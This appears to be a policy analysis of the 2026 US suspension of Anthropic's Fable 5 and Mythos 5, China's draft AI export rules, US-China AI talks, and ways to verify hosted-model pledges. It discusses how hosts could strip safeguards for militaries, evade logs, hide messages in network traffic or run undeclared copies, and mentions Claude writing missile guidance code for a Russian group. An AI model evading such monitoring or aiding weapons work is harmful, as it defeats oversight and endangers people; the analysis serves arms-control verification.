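On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for AI companies and the government to work together on releasing new frontier models. Ten days later, after Amazon's researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding letter of the kind export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets BIS tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, without first publishing a general rule. Anthropic got no warning, and the public learned the wording only when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

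The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

The regulations define a foreign person as, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. This distinction is hard for a host to apply. A French programmer in Boston with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a work visa could not, even though both might hold French passports and send requests through the same office network. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the order did not target.

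Lutnick granted the first exemption in a second letter on 26 June. It freed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

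So the model with fewer safeguards came back before the one with more. That order makes sense if officials trusted a list of known organisations more than a filter on a publicly available model, though it would seem backwards if the filters were their main worry. Anthropic uses the same reasoning to separate Mythos customers from Fable customers.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. It also promised to dedicate research teams to the government's concerns and to work on its proposed common scale for jailbreaks.

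These were promises in a company announcement, and they read more like a settlement than the terms of a licence. The government could still enforce them by sending another letter, which Bove mentions as a risk for a company preparing to go public.

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. This history does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, and Mayer Brown thinks that publicly reported facts about the models' hacking ability supported the concern. But a foreign government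 could not easily have told whether the administration was acting for safety or as part of a domestic dispute.

### Who got the new models first

The exemption also gave the government a say in which customers could use a frontier model. The government's influence extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June another American developer previewed its next models to the government and then, at the government's request, released them first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step towards broader availability while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases.

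No published order compelled the second company, though it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The public statements are less clear about who picked the partners. The government approved Anthropic's group, but officials could have written the list themselves or signed one the company had drawn up. The second company said only that it had shared the names.

Whether companies or government officials choose the users would matter in an agreement between states. If companies choose and just inform the government, a foreign state has to judge the companies' commercial and safety policies. If officials choose, access to the strongest models becomes an instrument of national policy, and the foreign state will assume that the armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the first to get it.

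### Does an answer release the model?

The case against Commerce starts from the fact that Fable users send prompts and get replies, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS has traditionally used "release" to mean that someone obtains a piece of the technology itself, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review argues that if using Fable isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

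Commerce could answer that distillation changes the legal position, because it lets others copy a model's abilities without moving its weights off the server. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, since it has itself complained about distillation.

Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn a chatbot's answer into a release, and compares the answer to object code, the translated form of source code that a computer runs. People can hardly read object code, but a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it with a lot of effort. The regulations nonetheless leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export.

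The comparison works best for the researcher in Boston, because the exclusion covers only deemed exports. A company that sends object code to Paris may still be exporting software. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it sent no part of the model.

The distillation argument also supports a narrower rule than Commerce needs. Copying on the scale that Anthropic alleges against MiniMax might justify requiring a licence for very heavy use, or for customers who build competing models, but it is hard to see how it justifies requiring one for a Canadian lawyer who asks a model three questions a day.

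Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests instead that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology. American law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, so working guidance code for a missile might qualify, whether a person or a model wrote it. This theory avoids the argument over release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

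Rozenshtein's theory is the most promising one for weapons work, since it would restrict only the dangerous material. But it doesn't justify the June order, because Commerce required a licence for the two models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to make. Answers that nobody has yet requested are also, at most, potential access. Under a rule based on this theory, the host would have to decide which answers need a licence, and camera-tracking code would be as hard for an export lawyer to judge as for a classifier.

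The order's two stated legal grounds also matched its restrictions only loosely. One was a provision about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce used it to restrict every foreigner in the world, a reach that Mayer Brown calls unprecedented, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That is a more natural basis for controlling a powerful AI model, but it does not settle whether using a model to answer a question counts as exporting the model.

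There is also an exception for software that a company has already disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review considers it a plausible defence for Anthropic, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's main defence, which is that customers never receive the model. If they never receive it, selling answers to millions of them does not disseminate it.

Sanctions law has the advantage of covering transactions and services, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already apply to certain cloud-based services. However, the statute behind them forbids controls on "informational materials", which arguably include Fable and its answers. A presidential order on foreign threats to information technology is another candidate, but it was written for imports.

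On balance, Commerce's critics have the stronger argument about ordinary answers. The government can control weights if it writes a rule for them, and it can probably control some particular answers. To control all remote use of a model by foreigners, it would need clearer authority than it showed in June.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked the court to annul the order and block its enforcement, arguing in part that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted and that the model and its answers are informational materials.

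A week later the government lifted the controls. That made a ruling on the main question less likely, because American courts generally don't decide disputes over orders that are no longer in effect. They make an exception for short-lived measures that may recur, and an 18-day suspension by letter might qualify.

Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. The firm infers that BIS lacks this authority now, since otherwise the bill would be unnecessary. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

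Companies don't know how far Commerce's reasoning in June extends. On a broad reading, any American cloud service built on AI could need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign staff who maintain it. On a narrow reading, Commerce was concerned only with two models that could produce working attacks on software. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds, using its holding category for items not yet on its permanent list. Developers would then know in advance whether their models were affected.

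### China's Announcement No. 48

China took up the same question in a more conventional way, by proposing changes to its catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Its Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft revision as Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The 23 in AI concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

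Across the three fields, the draft bans the export of 14 technologies and requires a licence for the other 26. The banned technologies include AI-driven methods for generating and mutating malicious code, and those that need a licence include AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls the revision "routine" and says the "vast majority" of AI technologies will remain freely exportable.

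For large models, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网), gives a threshold of two trillion parameters (weights). At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size fills four terabytes, about five times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Officials can check size fairly easily, and developers know beforehand whether a model will exceed the threshold. But size is a rough guide to danger, since the military model that EdgeRunner adapted from gpt-oss-20b has only about a hundredth of the threshold number of parameters.

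On the same day, the ministry published questions and answers explaining how the rules would apply to AI services. Its test is whether restricted technology leaves China. If a Chinese company serves foreign customers through an API, a website, an app or online business software, the technology stays in China and the export rules for large models don't apply. The rules do apply if the company installs a restricted model locally in another country.

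A company that runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad is an intermediate case. This counts as an export, but the ministry regards the risk as relatively controllable and offers simplified treatment such as automatic licences. The ministry evidently considers who controls the servers as well as which country they are in.

The ministry also excludes lightweight deployment on a user's own device from its controls on large models. This exclusion fits this logic badly, because the user then has a working copy of some model. Presumably the ministry expects such copies to be much smaller and weaker than the restricted original. They could still matter for drones and other weapons, which have to carry their software with them.

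Another gap concerns the most dangerous abilities. The spokesperson's statement that API service is not an export referred to models in the restricted category and did not mention the banned technologies, such as automated malicious code. A Chinese company whose hosted model could write such code for foreign customers would have reason to ask whether the exclusion applies before relying on it.

### Open weights and the interim register

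The draft restricts publication less than private sales. The catalogue does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that publishes a restricted model in future would qualify for an automatic licence, and the ministry promises that such exports can go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them.

Under these rules, a Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to install a very large model on one foreign bank's servers, but only an automatic one to release the same weights to everyone, including that bank. This makes little sense as a safeguard against misuse. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since free Chinese models attract developers abroad and the ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem. The automatic licence still gives Beijing advance notice of a release and a formal requirement that it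 could tighten later.

A temporary registration duty began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they:

- transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad
- license a technology held in China for use abroad
- let a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of the technology
- carry out any other export that the ministry tells them to register

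They give details of the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Exports under way on 16 October also count. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, so the register depends on honest reporting, at least at first.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both companies already served users abroad, and that service did not change.

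The API exclusion is part of a draft that Beijing could still change. The consultation closed on 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The draft contains no such limits on hosted services.

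### Service and custody

The Chinese draft's rules depend mainly on who holds a model's weights. The US Commerce Department applied roughly the same test for years, then abandoned it for two models in June.

| Arrangement | American practice before June 2026 | June letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Chinese draft, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering foreign users through an API or app | Not an export | Licence needed | Outside the controls |
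| Running the weights on the company's own servers abroad | No specific rule on weights enforced | Licence needed | Automatic licence available |
| Installing the weights on a foreign customer's servers | No specific rule on weights enforced | Licence needed | Licence needed |

A hosted-access pledge would fit the Chinese rules much better than the reasoning of the June letter, because the pledge depends on a legal distinction between using a model and holding its weights. Under the letter's reasoning, an American company that fully kept the pledge would still be exporting its model each time a foreigner used it.

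The custody line also has a weakness, which the first half of 2026 exposed. It does not depend on what a model's answers contain or how many it gives. Under the Chinese draft, a foreign laboratory could distil a restricted Chinese model through the API, and the developer would not count as having exported anything. The June letter was clumsy, but it responded to the fact that a service can deliver dangerous help while the weights stay in the country.

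Both sets of rules govern what foreigners may get, so neither would stop a government from giving the weights to its own army. The Chinese register would also be of little use to an American inspector, because companies report to a Chinese ministry and only about transfers abroad.

The suspension showed that a government can make a host shut down a frontier model quickly and that outsiders can see it happen, since customers everywhere lost Fable 5 at once. But those customers couldn't see whether any copy was still running inside the company or the government.

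### Countries that host no frontier model

The episode showed how dependent countries are when they have no comparable model of their own. A foreign business could follow Anthropic's rules, pay its bills and be based in an allied country, and still lose the service because of a letter to someone else. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations, so for a few days an electricity company in Michigan could qualify for Mythos while one in Canada could not, although both had as much reason to look for flaws in their software.

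Anthropic said it hoped its arrangement with Washington might become "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination". As described, the arrangement gives other governments no early access to new models and no say in a suspension.

Such countries can split their business between American and Chinese hosts, which protects them as long as the two governments don't restrict service at the same time. China has been encouraging them, with the ministry promising easier technology exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and support for AI in the Global South. But a country that accepts the offer still relies on someone else's server, and the talks that Reuters reported in July suggest that Beijing might also hold back its best models.

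A downloaded open-weight model is the safer backup. Nobody can withdraw it, and nearly any government can afford the hardware to run it, but the country gives up perhaps half a year of progress. After June, that tradeoff may look reasonable, at least for public services that can't tolerate an 18-day interruption.

A hosted-access pledge between the United States and China would put this reserve at risk, since it would stop China from publishing successors to today's best open models. Other countries would then depend on two governments for the strongest AI and would have good reason to demand guaranteed service in exchange for their support. Such a guarantee would be hard to write because a host has to be able to cut off a customer who is building weapons, and a government that loses access on those grounds will probably say the real reason was political.

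## What states would promise, and the problem of their own militaries

Unlike export rules, which govern what foreigners may receive, a hosted-access pledge would govern what each state does with its models at home. Diplomats would therefore have to turn "screened and logged hosting" into claims that outsiders could check. The six claims below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. "Covered models" means all models above an agreed level of ability, including their fine-tuned variants.

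### Six claims

| Claim | Example of a breach | Who could notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of covered models stay in declared data centres | An engineer copies the weights and drives them to an army base | The host's security staff; a foreign spy or a defector | Hours for the host; months or never for the other state |
| The host serves the model it has declared | A defence laboratory gets a stronger model under the same name | The host's engineers; foreign testers only if the public gets it too | Days for the public service; otherwise the next inspection at best |
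| Screening runs on every request | The host switches off its classifiers for one agency | The host's safety staff and the agency | At once for them; the next inspection for others |
| The host keeps complete logs for a fixed time | One agency's requests never reach the log | An inspector who compares the logs with bills or computing records | The next inspection, if those other records still exist |
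| The host identifies every customer | An intelligence service buys access through a front company | The host, by checking ownership; a rival intelligence service | Weeks to years |
| No covered model runs at an undeclared site | The army runs a copy in its own data centre | Intelligence services; a whistleblower | Months to years, or never |

The times are rough estimates, and they assume that inspectors visit every few months.

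A foreign government could test the public service without anyone's permission by opening ordinary accounts, sending the same questions every week and checking whether the answers changed or the filters stopped working. But a state that wanted to cheat would leave the public service unchanged and give one laboratory separate access that foreign testers couldn't buy.

The value of the logs depends on how long the host keeps them. If the host deletes logs after 30 days and inspectors come every 90 days, two-thirds of the record will be gone before they can read it.

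Undeclared sites are the hardest problem, because the claim covers a whole country, including any model that an army trained in secret and never put on a list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checking declared uses of AI chips from ruling out undeclared ones. It considers only projects that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. Training a frontier model fits that description, but running a copy of one may not. Llama 3.1 405B needs eight chips, and even a model that needed 20 times as many would take only 160. A hidden copy for one military unit could therefore fall far below the scale that the paper's methods are meant to detect.

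### Weapons work within the rules

A host could keep all six promises and still help a customer build a missile. A state-owned manufacturer could register under its own name, pass the ownership checks and send its requests to a covered model in a declared data centre. Its engineers might ask for code to track a fast target and steer a missile towards it. The classifiers would screen every request but allow them all, because the host's rules permit work for the national armed forces. The host would log everything and keep the logs for the agreed time. An inspector would find no breach, even though the manufacturer had obtained its guidance software through the host.

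This is possible because the claims describe how a host runs a model, not what the customer uses it for. The claim that "screening runs on every request" doesn't specify what the host screens for, and each state would presumably write its own list. Hosts already apply looser rules to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem. A state might prove that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, or that the model scored below a certain level on a risk test, but someone would still have to show that the rule addressed the original worry. Similarly, states could verify that a control exists without verifying that the model's use is peaceful.

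The six claims would still be useful because they would make it harder for criminals, terrorists and foreign armies to use the strongest models without supervision, which both governments want. But each government worries most about the other's armed forces and intelligence services, which are also the customers a host is least able to refuse.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to refuse its own government the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. It was otherwise willing to support military work in general. It had supplied Claude for the government's classified networks since June 2024, and it describes itself as the first frontier developer to do so.

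The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted both exceptions removed. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". He also wrote that it had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label he said was reserved for America's adversaries. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had until a Friday to comply or lose a contract worth $200 million.

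Amodei refused. He argued that the two exceptions had not, to the company's knowledge, slowed the military's use of Claude, and that fully autonomous weapons can't yet match the judgement of trained soldiers and need guardrails that don't exist today. Anthropic had offered to help the department make such weapons more reliable, but the department had not accepted. This objection to autonomous weapons concerned their reliability, so better technology could eventually remove it.

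The president then announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic promised to challenge the designation in court and argued that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from all business with the company, as he had implied. The department applied the designation in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

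Anthropic claimed a fairly limited right to refuse. In a later statement, it said that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". By that account, it could rule out a category of use in advance but would not judge a particular strike.

It is less clear what Anthropic could observe on the classified networks, because the public argument was about permission, not monitoring. OpenAI, a competitor, has alleged without giving details that other laboratories reduced or removed their safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. If this was true of Anthropic, its two exceptions would have depended largely on the department's honesty.

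A Chinese official could conclude from the episode that hosts can restrain a state, because an American host publicly refused its own country's military. The official could also conclude the opposite, because the company then lost its government business over the refusal, and a rival signed an agreement with the department on the day the deadline expired.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

The rival was OpenAI, which published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a day later. The account sets out three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

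OpenAI describes several ways to enforce them:

- The department gets the models only through the cloud, so OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those in a drone.
- OpenAI runs the safeguards, including the classifiers, and can update them.
- It doesn't have to supply models without safety training or with the guardrails off.
- Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government.
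- OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

If the arrangement works as described, it is encouraging evidence for hosted access, because OpenAI could screen a defence ministry's requests in classified settings. The company says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, but it said this at the start of the contract, before it could have had any record of enforcement.

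The department also got most of what it had demanded from Anthropic. The contract lets it use the models for "all lawful purposes", which is hardly different from "any lawful use". The restriction on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so part of the limit depends on the department's own policy.

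OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published wording best supports this for a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. OpenAI may have the better legal reading, but a rival state would be unwise to depend on it.

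OpenAI's argument about cloud hosting is also only partly convincing. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract rules out. That makes sense for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link. But cloud hosting doesn't restrict where the model's output is used. A hosted model can write guidance code, as Claude did for the Russian group, and a drone can then run that code without the model.

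On 2 March OpenAI strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance, which now forbid the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The commitment on intelligence agencies matters more to a foreign government, since the surveillance ban covers only Americans. But OpenAI and the department could undo that commitment by signing another contract, and they would have no duty to tell Beijing.

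The monitoring is similarly limited, because OpenAI's staff need American security clearances to see how the department uses the models, and they can't share what they learn with a foreign inspector. An arrangement like OpenAI's could satisfy all six claims, and China could still learn almost nothing about what the American military was doing with the model.

### Breakout

Arms-control specialists use "breakout" to mean a state's rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability. In nuclear agreements, the usual measure is the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb. This can take weeks or months in large plants, which gives inspectors a chance to notice and other states time to respond.

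A state that hosts a powerful model has much less left to do before its army can use the model without restrictions. The weights, chips and engineers are already in the country, and the data centre is running. Most of the safeguards are software around the model, which is how Anthropic can run both Fable and Mythos from the same weights. Removing the filters for an army might therefore take hours, though fine-tuning away the model's trained refusals would take longer.

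A government can also act quickly on a host, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. An order to remove safeguards would meet more resistance, judging by Anthropic's conduct in February, and the company could go to court. But a government needs only one willing host with a strong enough model. Chinese companies would probably find it harder to refuse publicly, so outsiders might never hear of such an order.

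Inspections would detect breakout slowly. A state that dropped its safeguards the day after a quarterly visit could have almost three months before the next one. It could also turn the inspectors away. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do, so the other side would at least get a warning.

The value of that warning depends on how long the forbidden work takes. An army that gains unrestricted help with drone guidance still has to test, build and deliver the drones, so a rival that learns of the breach after three months may have time to respond. But an intelligence service could use the same model to find and exploit flaws in foreign software within days. The warning would then come too late, unless the victim had already used its own models to repair the software.

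Breakout is somewhat less frightening because both sides could do it. If China dropped its safeguards, the United States could do the same within days, so neither could expect to keep the advantage for long. The danger is greatest when one side has a much better model, or when a few days' lead is enough for a decisive attack. Even then, a pledge could at most reveal a state's decision to drop its safeguards, not prevent it.

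### Exempting, declaring or banning military use

Negotiators could exempt use by military customers from the pledge, require each state to declare that use, or ban particular military purposes.

**An exemption** would be the easiest to agree on, because neither army would have to give anything up. The pledge would work as a joint policy against criminals, terrorists and other countries' weapons programmes. But an exemption would also make two of the six claims nearly useless. If armies may keep their own copies, the weights can lawfully leave the declared data centres. And if a foreign intelligence service found a covered model running at an unlisted site, the accused government could say the site was military and therefore exempt. Companies that do both civilian and military work would also have a reason to claim the exemption.

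Breakout would hardly matter under an exemption, since the army would already have an unrestricted model.

**Declaration** would let armies use the models but require each state to list where it ran military copies, which models they were and perhaps how many chips they used. The lists wouldn't show what the armies asked the models, but an unlisted site would still be a breach. If China declared 12 military sites and American intelligence found a thirteenth, the two governments' dispute would be about a specific site.

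A list of such sites would give a rival targets and show how much an army depends on AI. States could reveal less by declaring totals without addresses, though totals are much harder to check. They could also declare which agencies have access. The OpenAI contract shows that access can be limited by agency, since it excludes the department's intelligence agencies unless they sign a new agreement.

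**A ban on named purposes** would most directly address the uses people fear. The two governments might agree that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon. But a host's records are weak evidence of purpose, and the relevant ones would be among the most secret in either country. Also, if each side banned autonomous weapons only where its own policy required human control, as in OpenAI's contract, each would decide for itself how much it had promised. OpenAI can end its contract after a breach, whereas a state that suspected its rival of one could leave the pledge but couldn't switch off the rival's model.

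Declaration looks like the best of these options for a pledge about hosting, because it preserves the claim about undeclared sites and needs no access to military requests. States could also ban a few named purposes as statements of principle, as long as neither side believed it could check compliance. An exemption is probably the most likely outcome, because neither government has been willing to accept much so far.

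### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As far as the public record shows, neither government has proposed or accepted a hosted-access pledge. Their talks have so far produced a forum for discussion, a plan for an emergency channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and agreed to begin talks between their governments. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration would take place in September. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington of seeking talks out of fear that China was gaining an advantage.

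The negotiators met that month during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their exchanges as candid and constructive. At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

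The governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House claimed that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But a Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

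In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help the two sides agree on which models a pledge would cover. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

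The day after that meeting, Bessent announced the closest thing yet to a military commitment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview: that people should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The difference is large, because a single drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major operation.

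The Chinese account of the meeting was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call to keep AI "always" under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Such accounts are selective, so the omission doesn't contradict Bessent, but it leaves his description as the evidence for the understanding. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A state could also comply fully while running its strongest models without filters or logs, as long as a person approved each attack.

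Washington, meanwhile, has tried to deny China remote access. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The restriction covers chips, not hosted models, but it makes an early agreement on shared hosting rules look less likely.

The incident channel could support a later pledge. A government could use it to warn the other that a covered model's weights had been stolen, before copies appeared somewhere unexpected, or to explain a gap in its logs before the other government made an accusation. Berkowitz notes that it isn't yet clear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what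 would happen after an alert.

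## Technical checks on another state's data centres

If the United States and China signed a hosted-access pledge, each would want evidence that did not depend on the other's word. The verifying state couldn't rely on the host's logs, because a dishonest host could falsify them. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared models produced the declared answers, that the models and answers meet the agreed rules, that known data centres are doing nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist.

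### Sealing the record

Several research groups have described much the same system for the first three tasks. The most detailed account is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes the hardest case, in which each government works closely with its own companies and neither government trusts the other's chips.

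The system depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A host can therefore give the verifier a hash of its records without revealing them, and if it later alters the records, they will no longer match the hash.

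A commitment fixes what the host recorded, but the host may have left things out. Cankaya therefore assigns the hashing to network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, and places them on every link between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the very heavy traffic between chips running the same model stays inside it, away from the taps. A customer's request for camera-tracking code and the answer to it both pass through a tapped link. The tap can't distinguish the request from a file transfer or an engineer's remote login. It hashes all the traffic in batches and sends the verifier only the hashes.

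Each side has reason to distrust the other's equipment. A Chinese tap in an American data centre might send out secrets along with the hashes, while an American one might skip some of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using optical splitters, which are strands of glass fibre fused together so that the same light reaches both sides' equipment. Inspectors can check under a microscope that a splitter contains no electronics. The host sees every hash that leaves and recalculates it from its own copy of the traffic, so it notices any extra data.

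A sender can also hide messages in the network packet fields that it may fill freely, or in the time gaps between packets. The proposed gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To stop either side from choosing the random numbers, each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two.

In June 2026 this gateway existed only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Many of the gateway's parts already exist. Stock exchanges tap and timestamp their networks, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that scrubs packets at high speed. A treaty would probably need a simpler scrubber wired permanently into a chip, which nobody had made when Cankaya wrote the draft.

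Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The system would also need guards, cameras and radio sensors, at extra cost, because a tap is useless if the host can run another cable round it.

### Opening a sample

The verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The host brings this data in plain text to a secure audit site, where computers check that it matches the hashes and then run the same requests through the declared model. In Cankaya's draft, the site is a few isolated racks inside the host's own data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a neutral data centre that the states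 build and guard together.

Cankaya wants at least three sets of machines on the site, one from each side and one from a third party, each with different suppliers and software. The machines release a result only if all the sets produce the same one. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the list of hashes they checked.

This tests several parts of a pledge at once. If the host had secretly served a different model, the declared model wouldn't reproduce the recorded answers. The site could also check screening by running the declared classifiers on the sampled requests and seeing whether the host had blocked what they flag. It would test the logs by comparing them with the tapped traffic. The host would have to explain any outgoing data that was neither the answer to a logged request nor another declared transfer.

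A host could also run a secret job inside a tapped data centre and bring out only a short result. Cankaya suggests comparing the number of words the chips produced with the number they could have produced, which would reveal a large amount of unexplained capacity. Another proposal is to fill a machine's memory with random data, then request pieces of it with a very short deadline. A machine secretly holding another model in memory would not have room for all the data, so it would respond late. The company Amodo Design has begun early experiments with this method.

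### How many requests to check

Let f be the fraction of requests that break the rules and n the number that the verifier samples at random. One sampled request complies with probability 1 − f, and all n comply with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, a verifier that samples 30,000 has about a 95% chance of finding a breach (1 − 0.9999^30,000).

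| Requests that break the rules | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples | 300,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, so the verifier needs the same 30,000 samples whether the host answers 100 million requests or 100 billion. This makes spot checks practical even for a very large service.

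They work best against breaches of policy, such as a host turning off its classifiers for a large government agency. A single weapons team is much harder to find. If it sends 100 requests out of 100 million, it falls in the bottom row of the table, and 30,000 samples have only a 3% chance of including one of its requests.

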